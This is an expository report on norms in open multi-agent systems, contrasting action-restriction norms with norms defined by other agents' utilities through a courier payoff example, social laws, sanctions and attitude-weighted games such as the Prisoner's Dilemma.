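# Norms defined by other agents' utilities in open multi-agent systems

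## Agents, utilities and norms in open systems

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several agents act in a shared environment. An agent here is a program or robot that makes its own decisions and acts on them to reach its goals. Examples of multi-agent systems include an electronic marketplace where software buys and sells on behalf of people, and an office building where robots from several firms use the same corridors. Because these agents affect one another, designers usually lay down norms, which are standards of behaviour that the agents ought to keep.

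Most norms for artificial agents are action-restriction norms, which forbid, require or permit particular actions or states. An interaction-based norm leaves the choice of action open but specifies how an agent must treat the interests of the agents it meets. It might require a robot to give another robot's loss half the weight of its own, to avoid leaving the other worse off than if they had never met, or to pick the outcome that is fairest to everyone. Whether an action breaks such a norm depends on how it affects the others, so the same action can comply with the norm in one situation and break it in another. Such norms are fairly easy to set up between two robots built by one engineer, but much harder in open systems, where agents of unknown design come and go and where people most need norms.

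### Norms and sanctions

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes norms as prescriptions for how the members of a group ought to behave in a given situation. In multi-agent systems, they usually take the form of obligations, permissions or prohibitions. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) follows the philosopher G. H. von Wright in holding that a complete prescription specifies whom it binds, what action it concerns, in what circumstances it applies, and whether the action is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. For example, under an energy market rule, a seller (whom) that has a contract with a buyer (circumstances) must (obligation) supply the agreed amount of energy without interruption (action).

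On this understanding, a norm must be something an agent can break. Norms exist by agreement among the members of a society, much as money and ownership do. An agreement does not physically prevent anyone from breaking it, so the seller in the energy market can stop supplying energy.

An agent that breaks a norm may be sanctioned. In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues define a sanction broadly, as any reaction to the breach or keeping of a norm whose main aim is to promote compliance, so thanks and praise also count. Computer scientists more often use the word only for penalties imposed on an agent for breaking a norm, and that narrower sense is more useful here. In their example of an energy market, a provider that interrupts the supply may face a fine of between 1 and 5% of its monthly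 profit, and a regulator may bar a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. Customers can also sue, switch to another broker, or tell others that the broker is unreliable.

### Utility, payoffs and equilibrium

An agent's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent, by its own preferences. Utilities help predict what agents will do and measure how their actions affect others. A utility may represent money, energy saved, or anything else the agent wants. A utility of 5 may not mean as much to one agent as to another, so any norm that adds or compares different agents' utilities has to assume a common scale.

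Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) work through a small example in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. Agents want to post content on a website whose norms forbid, for instance, abusive comments and copyrighted images. In each round one agent submits a post, and another may check it before it appears. An agent gets a utility of 1 when its own post appears, loses a small amount (α, between 0 and 1) when it checks another agent's post, and gets 0 in a round in which it does neither. In the first version of the model, agents break the norms only by accident, so a post that breaks them gives its author the same utility as one that doesn't.

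A payoff table lists each agent's utility for every combination of actions the agents can take. The utility profile is the set of utilities that all the agents concerned assign to every outcome open to them. Much of what follows depends on who knows the utility profile and what happens to a norm when the profile changes.

The standard prediction for self-interested agents with given payoffs is a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Alechina and colleagues use a slightly looser version, the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

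Their website also shows why an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. An agent pays a token to post, earns tokens when it finds a bad post, and volunteers to check posts only while it holds fewer than a threshold number of tokens. If every agent sets its threshold at zero, nobody checks posts, everybody gets to post, and no agent has a reason to change its behavior on its own. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a bad one for the website, which may face fines or lawsuits over its content. Alechina and colleagues therefore look for other equilibria, in which agents do volunteer. Norms and sanctions are generally also meant to move agents away from bad outcomes. If such an outcome is stable because each agent is doing the best it can for itself, urging agents to behave differently won't change it, so somebody has to change the available actions or the payoffs.

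### What makes a system open

Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a multi-agent system open if outsiders do not know the agents' internal architecture, the agents do not necessarily share a notion of global utility (a common measure of success that all of them try to raise), and nobody can predict how the agents will behave and interact. Because different parties build the agents for conflicting purposes, an agent may fail to conform to the system's rules or may choose not to. Electronic marketplaces and negotiation protocols are typical examples.

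Many other writers define openness by free entry and exit. Artikis and Pitt mention this usage, but their own definition does not depend on it, so a marketplace with a fixed membership could be open in their sense. This report combines the two ideas and calls a system open if agents of different, unknown design can enter and leave it and may break its rules. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues describe similar agents when they list the features of agents that make regulation useful. These agents come and go at will, may be malicious or merely incompetent, and act for different principals (the people or organisations they represent), whose goals may clash.

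In a closed system, a designer can avoid the problem of compliance by programming the agents to behave. Yoram Moses, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in their work on artificial social systems, which Artikis and Pitt review. Before the agents start to act, the designer fixes a set of social laws that forbid certain actions in certain states. The laws must leave every agent at least one permitted action in every state, and each agent makes its own plans within the permitted actions. If the designer chooses the laws well, an agent with an acceptable goal can always find a lawful plan that reaches it, provided that all the other agents obey the laws too. One application is mobile robots on a grid. If the robots have a single owner, the owner can meet this condition by programming all of them to obey.

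The designer of an open system cannot ensure that every agent is built to follow its norms. Some agent designs, including several described by Yan and colleagues, contain a filter that discards any action which would break a norm the agent has adopted. But the designer can install such a filter only in their own agents, and other people write the agents that arrive from outside. The designer could publish the filter and ask everyone to include it, but an owner whose agent benefits from breaking the norm has a reason to leave it out, and nobody else can inspect the agent's code to check. Even an agent built to follow norms may break them, because, as *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) points out, agents can join an open system without knowing its norms.

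Fornara and Colombetti (2008) hold that an open system needs enforcement because it makes members' behaviour predictable enough for an agent to deal with the system rationally. But an agent may escape penalties by leaving and coming back under a new identity.

The agents' hidden internals can also make compliance with interaction-based norms hard to verify. Artikis and Pitt remark that compliance with a social law in an open system can be verified only if the law's conditions do not refer to the agents' mental states, because nobody has access to them. A prohibition on entering a certain corridor easily meets this requirement, but a norm that refers to another agent's utility may not, because the preferences of an agent of unknown design are also internal. The norm then needs an observable proxy for utility, such as a report from the agent or an estimate from its behaviour, and either can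 be wrong.

### Regimentation and regulation

A designer who cannot change the agents themselves can still shape the environment in which they act. Noriega and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so, regimentation and regulation, and credit the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. Regimentation means building the system so that a forbidden action is impossible. Regulation leaves the action possible but influences agents to choose not to take it. Noriega and colleagues illustrate both with a bank. The bank can regiment overdrafts by having its software refuse every transaction that would take an account below zero. It cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than the account holds, so it can only regulate this by making a rule against it and attaching consequences to a breach. The two cases differ because the bank controls its own account records but not the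 customer.

*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, states the contrast in terms of payoffs. In its example, a robot arm chooses between a permitted move and a forbidden one, such as lifting a block that has another block on top of it. The forbidden move pays the arm 1 and the permitted move pays 0, so an arm that follows its own interest breaks the norm. Regimentation removes the forbidden move from the game, which makes a breach impossible. Regulation, which the paper calls enforcement, keeps both moves but changes their consequences. A fine of 2 for the forbidden move would be enough to make the permitted one more attractive, and breaking the norm would then be irrational.

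Policy makers often prefer regimentation, which seems the safer of the two approaches because it stops agents from breaking a norm by mistake. But the people who write norms also make mistakes and cannot foresee every circumstance, so regimentation can also prevent breaches that would benefit everyone. Boella and colleagues warn against what they see as a natural tendency to regiment every norm into the system, because norms are general directives that cannot cover all cases.

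Some norms also cannot be regimented at all. A locked door can keep an agent out of a room, but an obligation requires the agent to do something, and there is usually no way to make an autonomous agent act. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a rule that borrowers must return library books within two weeks. Their other example is a prohibition on throwing a six with a die. Nobody knows before a throw whether it will break the rule, so a system that blocks actions in advance would have to forbid throwing the die at all. The alternative is to allow the throw and undo it if a six comes up. Interaction-based norms often raise the same problem. To block in advance every action that harms a certain agent, a system would need information about what harms that agent at that moment. Without it, the system can only respond afterwards, if the harm is discovered.

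### The courier example

One small example is enough to compare the kinds of norm. A courier robot, R, has to cross a building and can take the direct route, make a detour, or wait. Its choice affects another agent, S, which has no choice to make. The table gives the payoffs at three times of day, with R's utility first and S's second.

| Time | Direct | Detour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | (10, 1) | (7, 8) | (3, 9) |
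| Afternoon | (10, 8) | (7, 3) | (3, 9) |
| Evening | (10, 4) | (6, 7) | (3, 9) |

S gets 9 whenever R waits, regardless of the time of day. In the morning, S gets only 1 if R goes directly, but nearly as much from the detour as from waiting. In the afternoon, S gets 8 if R goes directly and 3 if R makes the detour. In the evening, S again does better with the detour, getting 7 rather than 4, but the difference is smaller than in the morning. R's own payoffs hardly change, except that the detour is worth 6 to R in the evening instead of 7.

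If R considers only its own utility, it always takes the direct route, which gives it 10, its highest possible payoff at every hour. Since S has no move, this is also the Nash equilibrium in all three rows, including the morning, when S gets almost nothing.

An action-restriction norm for this building would specify a route, for instance by forbidding R to take the direct one. An interaction-based norm would tie R's choice to S's payoffs without specifying a route, for instance by giving those payoffs a set weight in R's decision or by forbidding R to leave S below a baseline payoff.

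## Norms that name actions and norms that refer to utilities

Treating a norm as a function makes the difference between the two kinds of norm exact. Let s be the state, which covers every fact about the situation that does not depend on anyone's preferences, such as the time, the robots' positions and what has happened so far. Let u be the utility profile. A norm for the courier R is a function N(s, u) that gives the set of actions R may take in state s when the agents' utilities are u. A prohibition removes an action from this set, and an obligation removes every action that would not fulfil it.

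An action-restriction norm depends only on the state s, so N gives the same set for any two utility profiles in the same state. For an interaction-based norm, there is at least one state in which N gives different sets for two profiles that differ only in the utilities of agents other than R. The condition about other agents is needed because some norms vary only with the actor's own utility. Under the rule "take the detour unless it lowers your utility by more than 5", for example, what R may do depends on R's utility but not on S's, so the rule belongs to neither class.

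The courier norm "do not cost S more than you gain" is interaction-based. The baseline for gains and losses is what each agent gets if R waits. In the morning, the direct route gives R 10 instead of 3, a gain of 7. It gives S 1 instead of 9, a loss of 8, so the norm forbids R from taking it. The table shows the same calculation for both routes at all three times.

| Time | Direct: R's gain, S's loss | Detour: R's gain, S's loss | What R may do |
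|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 7, 8 | 4, 1 | Detour or wait |
| Afternoon | 7, 1 | 4, 6 | Direct or wait |
| Evening | 7, 5 | 3, 2 | Direct, detour or wait |

R can choose any permitted action. If it maximizes only its own payoff, it will take the detour in the morning and the direct route at the other two times.

A designer who already had this table could get the same result without mentioning utilities, by forbidding the direct route in the morning and the detour in the afternoon. Whenever the state determines the utilities through a known function, u = U(s), the norm N(s, U(s)) depends only on s, so a list of forbidden actions can replace it. Watching R on an ordinary day therefore won't show which kind of norm it follows. An observer can tell them apart by holding the state fixed and varying the utilities. Suppose S's morning and afternoon payoffs are swapped and nothing else changes,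 including the time of day. The interaction-based norm now allows R to take the direct route in the morning, while the list still forbids it.

### How to write an action restriction

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) wrote *On social laws for artificial agent societies* with mobile robots in mind. A project at Stanford planned to put about 100 of them in one building, with members of the department each programming their own. A single programmer could not realistically control them all, but if the programmers worked without constraints, the robots might have to negotiate at every step or flood a central controller with requests. A social law was meant as a compromise between these two approaches. Their simplest example is a rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path.

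Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), where a is an action and φ is a condition on states. An agent may not do a in any state where φ is true. The law contains at most one pair for each action, so φ has to cover all the circumstances in which the law forbids that action. A law for the courier could be

{(direct, morning)}

and a designer who also wanted to forbid the detour in the afternoon would add the pair (detour, afternoon). In terms of the function N, the permitted set in state s contains every action except those whose condition φ is true in s. Utilities play no part.

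Social laws in this form have no deadlines or penalties. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a notation that has both. A conditional prohibition is a list of four items, (cond, P(φ), d, san), and a conditional obligation has the same form with O in place of P. Here cond is the condition that activates the norm, φ is what the agent must avoid or achieve, d is the deadline, and san is the sanction. One prohibition for the courier is

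(morning, P(R on direct route), noon, R fined).

The prohibition becomes active in a state where it is morning. R violates it by being on the direct route before noon, which makes "R fined" true. If R stays off that route until noon, it has obeyed. By contrast, if R has an obligation to deliver a parcel by five o'clock, it obeys by delivering the parcel before then and violates the norm if the deadline comes first.

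Under this definition, the agents' current positions may not be enough to tell whether there has been a violation. R could be in the same place at the same time in two histories but have an active prohibition in only one of them, so s has to include past events. Alechina, Dastani and Logan express the violation condition in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. R violates the prohibition at a given moment if φ is true, d is not, and the activating condition either is true at that moment or was true at an earlier one, with neither φ nor d true in between. The formula refers only to the present and the past, so an observer can judge whether there is a violation without waiting to see what happens next.

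A third notation is the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts are true at a given time from a record of events. An event can initiate a fact or terminate it, and the fact holds from the event that initiates it until one that terminates it. In this notation the courier norm needs three rules:

- Initiates(clock(08:00), forbidden(R, direct), t)
- Terminates(clock(12:00), forbidden(R, direct), t)
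- Initiates(enter(R, direct), fined(R), t) if HoldsAt(forbidden(R, direct), t)

The direct route is forbidden to R from eight o'clock until noon, and R incurs a fine if it enters the route during that time. The advantage of such rules is that a computer can apply them to a log of events to work out what each agent may do at any moment and which agents have incurred fines. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, present a framework for executable specifications of this sort, intended for open societies such as electronic markets and negotiation protocols.

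### Why a limit on harm is harder to write

All of these notations can express "R may not take the direct route in the morning", but it is much harder to express "R may not reduce S's utility by more than R gains" in them.

The notations can express complex norms, so the difficulty lies elsewhere. Alechina, Dastani and Logan discuss a rule under which a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else with 5% interest within 15 days, or else with 10% interest within a month. They also defend temporal logic against the charge that it cannot express real-life norms. The disputed example is a privacy rule that forbids collecting personal information without a court's authorisation, but excuses an illegal collection if the collector later destroys the data. It also forbids collecting medical information whenever collecting personal information is not permitted. They write three formulas that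 sort every possible history into fully compliant, compliant after making amends, and violating. They argue that the earlier attempt to express the rule failed because it mistranslated "permitted" as "will eventually happen".

The courier norm requires a comparison of amounts. In the notation for conditional norms, φ is built from statements that are either true or false, not from quantities. If payoffs were whole numbers from 0 to 10, a designer could in principle list every case. But the verdict on a single route depends on four numbers, since R and S each have one payoff from the route and another from waiting, so the list would have 11⁴, or 14,641, combinations.

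The designer could instead introduce one statement, "S loses more from the direct route than R gains", and forbid the route whenever it is true. The result is written like an ordinary social law, (direct, loss exceeds gain), but it is still an interaction-based norm, because the truth of the condition depends on utilities, and facts that depend on preferences are not part of s. The notation also doesn't make the comparison, so somebody has to make it elsewhere and supply the answer.

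The norm also compares two courses of events, since S's loss is the difference between what it gets and what it would have got if R had waited. A formula of linear temporal logic is true or false of a single history, so it cannot refer to the history in which R waited. Branching-time logics, which Alechina, Dastani and Logan also cover, can express that another continuation exists. But a formula stating that S could have avoided a loss does not give the size of the loss.

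The event calculus has more room, since its facts can contain numbers. A designer could add a rule that forbids R to take an action a whenever

payoff(S, wait) − payoff(S, a) > payoff(R, a) − payoff(R, wait).

This is exactly the courier norm. But the rule can be applied only if the four payoffs are recorded as facts, and facts enter the record either at the start or through an event. A sensor on the corridor door can record R's entry as an event, but S's payoffs would have to come from a proxy such as S's own report.

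### Norms that name who benefits

Some notations do mention the agents whose interests are at stake. In *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno propose a general template for norms. It lists a norm's required goals, the addressees who must achieve them, the beneficiaries, the context, the exceptions, and any rewards and punishments. In the courier's case, R would be the addressee, S the beneficiary, a clear corridor the goal and the morning the context, with perhaps an exception for fire alarms. The list of beneficiaries may be empty, and the template has no entry for how much anyone benefits. Deleting S from the norm would not change what R must do, but it would still matter, because an agent deciding whether to comply may care whom the norm is for, and because beneficiaries may claim compensation if the addressee fails them.

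A directed norm goes further by making one agent owe something to another. *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, by Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos, describes an obligation as having a target, who must act, and a creditor, who wants the target to comply. The obligation also has a condition that triggers it, a result to achieve and a deadline. The paper's example is a student who has borrowed a book and owes it to the library to return it within a week. In the courier example, R could owe it to S to complete its crossing via the detour before noon.

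Oren and colleagues do give the creditor preferences. If two courses of events differ in how often the target violates the obligation, a rational creditor prefers the one with fewer violations. This preference depends on the number of violations, not on how bad each one is for the creditor. In an interaction-based norm, preferences determine the obligation, but here the obligation determines part of what the creditor prefers. The creditor's preferences don't determine what the target must do, so if S came to prefer that R use the direct route, R would still owe S the detour.

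Oren and colleagues assume that the target may have no interest of its own in complying, and suggest two reasons it might comply anyway. It may fear sanctions, which their model covers. It may also take the creditor's preferences into account, as people keep obligations to friends because they care how those friends feel. Oren and colleagues leave this second reason to future work, but it would bring the creditor's interests into the target's decision much as an attitude does.

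Odelstad and Boman (2018), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, come closer, although they do not mention creditors. They write a norm as an ordered pair of a ground and a consequence. The ground is a condition that one or more agents may satisfy, and the consequence specifies what the agent whose turn it is may or must do about a further condition. They illustrate this with robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected zone of nine squares around it, and the norms limit how much the zones may overlap. For instance, if two robots' zones don't overlap, neither robot may move in a way that makes the zones overlap by two or three squares.

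The algebra divides the consequences of norms into seven types, which differ in whether the agent may bring a condition about, may prevent it, and may remain passive. Any norm against harming others needs the distinction between two of these types. Let d be the condition "S's payoff is below 5". A norm of type 7 prohibits every action that leads to a state where d is true, whereas a norm of type 4 prohibits an action only if d is false beforehand and true afterwards. If S's payoff is already below 5 and R cannot raise it to 5, type 7 prohibits all of R's actions, including waiting, while type 4 prohibits none of them because R would not have caused the payoff to fall below 5.

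The formal definitions allow a designer to use a condition like d, but Odelstad and Boman do not use one. Their conditions for the waste collectors concern positions on the grid. A robot consults utility only after removing the prohibited actions, when it picks the remaining action that its own utility function ranks highest. No other robot's utility affects this choice. The algebra would also need an addition to express "do not cost S more than you gain", because it compares whether a condition is true before and after an action, whereas the courier norm compares how much two agents gain or lose relative to R's waiting.

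### Borderline cases

State-based norms specify which states agents must avoid or bring about, and leave the choice of actions to them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan give the example of a lift that may not hold more than eight people. Logicians often write such norms as counts-as rules, for example that a state where a borrower has an overdue book counts as a violation. The lift rule is an action-restriction norm because whether it is violated doesn't depend on anyone's utility. A ninth passenger breaks it even if the other eight are happy to make room. State-based norms are easy to confuse with interaction-based norms because both concern results and often involve several agents.

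Sanctions involve the utilities of the agent that pays them. A fine of 4 for using the direct route in the morning would reduce R's payoff from 10 to 6, and R would then prefer the detour, which gives it 7. The fine changes u, but not what R is permitted to do. In the library example of Oren and colleagues, the student would rather avoid a fine than achieve any other goal. The system at first has two equilibria, one where the student returns the book and one where it doesn't. If the library obliges a finance agent to fine late borrowers, the student's obligation stays the same, but the only remaining equilibrium is the one where the student returns the book on time.

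A charge on R equal to whatever S loses is a harder case. R would then take the detour in the morning and the direct route at other times, just as it would if it were self-interested but followed the norm "do not make S lose more than you gain". But R has no duty to choose either route. The duty falls on the official who collects the charge, and the official's norm is interaction-based because the correct amount depends on S's utility. López y López and colleagues similarly treat the duty to punish as a separate norm, which has its own addressees and becomes active when an agent violates the original norm.

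Many norms benefit others without referring to their utilities. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest laws that would require robots to return shared tools to their places and to tell other robots the location of any tool they have used. Such laws exist to serve the other robots, but a robot must return a tool even when no other robot wants it. The designer considers utilities only when choosing the law. The benefit can even disappear when circumstances change. For example, a ban on the direct route at all hours would raise S's payoff from 1 to 8 in the morning, but in the afternoon R would respond by taking the detour, and S's payoff would fall from 8 to 3.

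"Give way to ambulances" is an action restriction. Its purpose is to help patients who would suffer from a delay, but drivers only have to recognise a vehicle with its siren on. A driver who is late for a job interview must still give way, even if the patient has only a sprained wrist, because changing the utilities while the siren is on does not change what the norm requires. "Give way to whoever would lose most by waiting" would be an interaction-based norm, though it would often lead to the same behaviour.

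"Do not wake sleeping residents" is less clear, because it names an effect on another person. Read literally, it is still an action restriction, because whether someone is asleep is a fact about the state. A robot that wakes a resident breaks the norm even if the resident wanted to be woken for a parcel. But people might well read the sentence as shorthand for "do not disturb residents", where disturbing someone means doing something to them that they would rather you didn't. On that reading, waking the resident who wanted the parcel doesn't break the norm, and the norm is interaction-based. Words such as "disturb", "harm" and "nuisance" often make a norm depend on utilities even when it seems to be about actions.

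A rule that requires consent is an action restriction. Suppose R may enter S's office only if S has said yes. S will usually say yes when it benefits from the visit, so R's behaviour will tend to follow S's utility. However, saying yes is an observable event and therefore part of the state, so R has complied even if S said yes but secretly minded. In the same situation, R would have broken a norm against making S worse off, although it might have a good excuse. A norm that relies on reported utilities is also an action restriction if the report itself decides what is permitted. It is interaction-based if the report is only evidence of S's utility and could be wrong about whether R complied.

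### What action restrictions do better

An observer can check an action restriction without knowing anyone's preferences, and designers can check some properties before the system starts. If the norms are written in the branching-time logic CTL, a program can test a model of the system for violations in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. To do the same for an interaction-based norm, the model would have to include each agent's utilities, which the designer of an open system doesn't have before the agents arrive. S also cannot change what an action restriction permits by exaggerating its own losses.

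Other agents can also predict what an agent will do if it obeys an action restriction. Shoham and Tennenholtz build this into their model by making the possible results of an action depend on both the current state and the social law in force. Without traffic laws, a car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or may crash. If everyone obeys suitable laws, the driver can count on completing the turn without knowing where anyone else is going. A stricter law may remove possible results and never adds any, but it also leaves the driver with fewer actions to choose from.

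Interaction-based norms make prediction harder. A third robot would need to know the payoffs of both R and S to predict whether the direct route would be free in the morning. If the norm is "keep right", two robots that meet head-on each know what to do and what to expect from the other. If it is "the robot with less to lose gives way", they first have to find out each other's losses, probably by exchanging messages at every meeting, which is the kind of negotiation that social laws were meant to make unnecessary.

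In some cases a designer can prove what restrictions on actions will achieve. Shoham and Tennenholtz do this for robots on an n-by-n grid. If the robots have no sensors, the law requires them all to keep moving along one circuit through every square. They never collide, and each reaches its destination in a number of steps at most proportional to n². But a robot may have to travel nearly the whole circuit to reach an adjacent square.

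Their second law is for robots that can detect others one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, with special rules for movement inside each block. If the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n, a robot that would need t steps on its own can reach its goal in about t + 2n. For a journey of n steps, this is about three times as long as on an empty grid. The proofs do not depend on where the other robots want to go or how much they value getting there.

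These advantages come with drawbacks for the designer. Agents must be able to detect whatever the law mentions. As Shoham and Tennenholtz point out, agents can follow a law against dropping litter in public places only if they can recognise both litter and public places. They also prove that finding a law that still lets every agent reach its goals is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. The designer only has to solve this problem once, before the agents start, and it becomes easier if the agents have a suitably modular structure. But solving it in advance requires the designer to know what the agents will be able to do.

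The guarantees also depend on every agent obeying, and Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that obeying some of the laws might be irrational if each agent has a different designer. Interaction-based norms have the same problem, since R loses 3 by taking the detour in the morning whichever kind of norm requires it.

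## Norms that set a weight on another agent's utility

The simplest interaction-based norm gives another agent's utility a fixed weight. An agent that keeps it acts as if it were maximising

own payoff + a × the other agent's payoff,

where the weight a is the agent's attitude to the other. An agent with an attitude of 0 ignores the other's payoff, and an agent with an attitude of 1 counts it as fully as its own. If the attitude is negative, the agent will give up some of its own payoff to make the other worse off. The norm governs only what the agent does, so a selfish robot complies if it picks the action that an agent with the required attitude would pick.

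For the courier R, the three options have these values:

| Time | Direct | Detour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 10 + a | 7 + 8a | 3 + 9a |
| Afternoon | 10 + 8a | 7 + 3a | 3 + 9a |
| Evening | 10 + 4a | 6 + 7a | 3 + 9a |

In the morning, the detour gives R 3 less utility than the direct route and gives S 7 more, so R switches to the detour once a exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. In the evening, the detour gives R 4 less and S only 3 more. R would switch only if a exceeded 4/3, so it stays on the direct route for any attitude up to 1. In the afternoon, R also stays on the direct route for any positive attitude up to 1, but a hostile R with a below −0.6 would take the detour, giving up 3 to make S lose 5.

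This norm is stricter than the rule that S must not lose more than R gains, which allowed R any action whose total payoff was at least as high as that of waiting. With an attitude of 1, R has to choose the action with the highest total. In the evening that is the direct route, so R would break the norm by waiting, even though S likes waiting best. A designer who wants to allow extra generosity can make the weight a minimum. The norm also doesn't guarantee S any particular payoff. In the evening S gets 4 instead of 9, even though R complies fully.

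### When both agents have a choice

S has no move in the courier example, so R needs only the payoffs to work out what the norm requires. When both agents can act, the best action for one usually depends on what the other will do, which depends on the other's attitude. Damer and Gini (2008), in *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, therefore give each agent one number for its attitude and another for its belief, which is its estimate of the other agent's attitude.

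They keep attitudes between −1 and 1 because an agent outside that range would care more about the other's payoff than about its own, which they consider irrational. At −1, an agent cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. For agents A and B with payoffs U and attitudes α, the modified game has the payoffs

U′(A) = U(A) + α(A) × U(B)

U′(B) = U(B) + α(B) × U(A).

A does not know B's attitude, so it uses its belief about that attitude. It finds a Nash equilibrium of the modified game and plays its part of that equilibrium in the original game, whose payoffs both agents receive. B does the same with its own attitude and belief. If either belief is wrong, the two agents solve different games.

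In *Cooperation between Self-Interested Agents in Normal Form Games*, Damer (2011) credits the model to a 1974 article by N. Frohlich, who proposed it to explain why people cooperate. Damer uses it to choose actions for artificial agents.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the steps. Each agent either cooperates or defects, and A's payoff comes first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
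| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent defects because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The only Nash equilibrium therefore gives each agent 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

Now suppose that both have an attitude of 0.8 and know this about each other. Each adds 0.8 times the other's payoff to its own. Mutual cooperation becomes worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 to each of them, and cooperating with a defector becomes worth 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. The full modified game is:

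| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 5.4, 5.4 | 4, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 4 | 1.8, 1.8 |

Cooperation is now better for A whatever B does, since 5.4 is more than 5 and 4 is more than 1.8. The same is true for B. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each agent a payoff of 3 in the original game instead of 1.

With attitudes of 0.5 the result is less tidy:

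| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each agent now does best by doing the opposite of the other. In two equilibria, one agent cooperates and gets 0 in the original game while the other defects and gets 5. In a third, each cooperates with probability 2/3 and gets about 2.56 on average. More generally, an agent prefers to cooperate with a defector if its attitude is above 1/4, and with a cooperator if its attitude is above 2/3. Between these values, its choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

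A's choice also depends on what it believes about B's attitude. Suppose A has an attitude of 0.5. If it believes that B's attitude is 0, it expects B to defect, and it cooperates because 2.5 is more than 1.5. If it believes that B's attitude is 1, it expects B to cooperate, and it defects because 5 is more than 4.5. So an observer who sees A defect cannot work out A's attitude without also estimating its belief. A treats B worse here when it thinks B is generous, because nothing in the weighted total it maximises rewards B for kindness. Damer and Gini's agents do reciprocate, but by adjusting their attitudes from one game to the next.

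### Average effects in random games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone knows which action is cooperative. Damer and Gini wanted a method for games in which no action is labeled cooperative, so they generated games at random. Each agent had 16 actions, which makes 256 combinations, and for each combination they drew each agent's payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. They averaged the results over 1,000 games for many pairs of attitudes. In the main simulations, the agents knew each other's attitudes and played the same equilibrium.

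Damer (2019), in *Cooperation in Games*, reports that the average payoff rose from 0.80 to 0.90 when both agents adopted an attitude of 1. Attitudes of 0.2 raised it to 0.87, so a fairly small weight produced most of the gain.

The other agent's attitude had the largest effect on an agent's payoff. Against a hostile opponent, an agent did badly whatever its own attitude was, though it lost least with an attitude near 0. Against a well-disposed opponent, it did slightly better with an attitude of 0.1 than with 0, and higher attitudes lowered its payoff a little. Damer explains this small benefit by the other agent's expectations. A selfish agent might abandon an outcome that is good for both agents to get one that is slightly better for itself and much worse for the other. An agent with even a small positive attitude won't do this, so the other can safely aim for the good outcome.

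With only two actions each, an agent's payoff depended mostly on the other agent's attitude, and its own best attitude was close to 0. As the number of actions grew, payoffs rose and both agents did well over a wide range of positive attitudes. This plateau was clear at 16 actions and rose further up to 64, because having more combinations of actions makes it more likely that one of them is good for both agents. If only one agent had extra actions, the other usually did worse, especially when the agent with more actions was hostile.

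These averages depend on how the simulation generates its games. When Damer and Gini drew payoffs from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, the plateau disappeared and agents had more reason to be less generous than their opponents. Results also varied a lot between games. In some two-action games, attitudes made no difference because the same pair of actions was best for both agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an attitude of 0.2 would have no effect, even though it produced most of the gain in the random games.

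The gains also depend on the agents having accurate beliefs about each other's attitudes. When both agents assumed that the other was indifferent, they could not cooperate. When each assumed that the other shared its own attitude, they did slightly worse than if both had held the lower of the two attitudes. Small random errors in belief did less harm. Asking the other agent does not solve the problem, because an indifferent agent could gain by claiming an attitude of 1, and an agent that believed the claim nearly always lost as a result.

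### Weighting loyalty instead of payoffs

Researchers had given agents social motives before Damer and Gini did. In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, Glass and Grosz (2003) describe 1999 work by Kalenka and Jennings, who proposed several principles for "socially responsible" agents and tested them on a warehouse loading task in which agents had to decide whether to help one another. Glass and Grosz point out that the principles were specific to that domain, whereas an attitude can be applied to any game whose payoffs are known.

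Glass and Grosz studied agents that had to choose between their team's work and better-paid work elsewhere. In their simulation, SPIRE, 12 agents shared up to 400 tasks a week, such as maintaining a cluster of computers. They also received 250 to 350 outside offers a week, which paid more on average but each clashed with a team task. When an agent took an offer, all team members shared the resulting cost equally, and the agent tended to get less valuable tasks in later weeks.

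Glass and Grosz represented social consciousness by giving each agent a private score in "brownie points". An agent that turned down an outside offer worth v to do a team task worth t gained v/t points. An agent that abandoned the task for the offer lost t²/v points. To decide, the agent put expected income and points on comparable scales and chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

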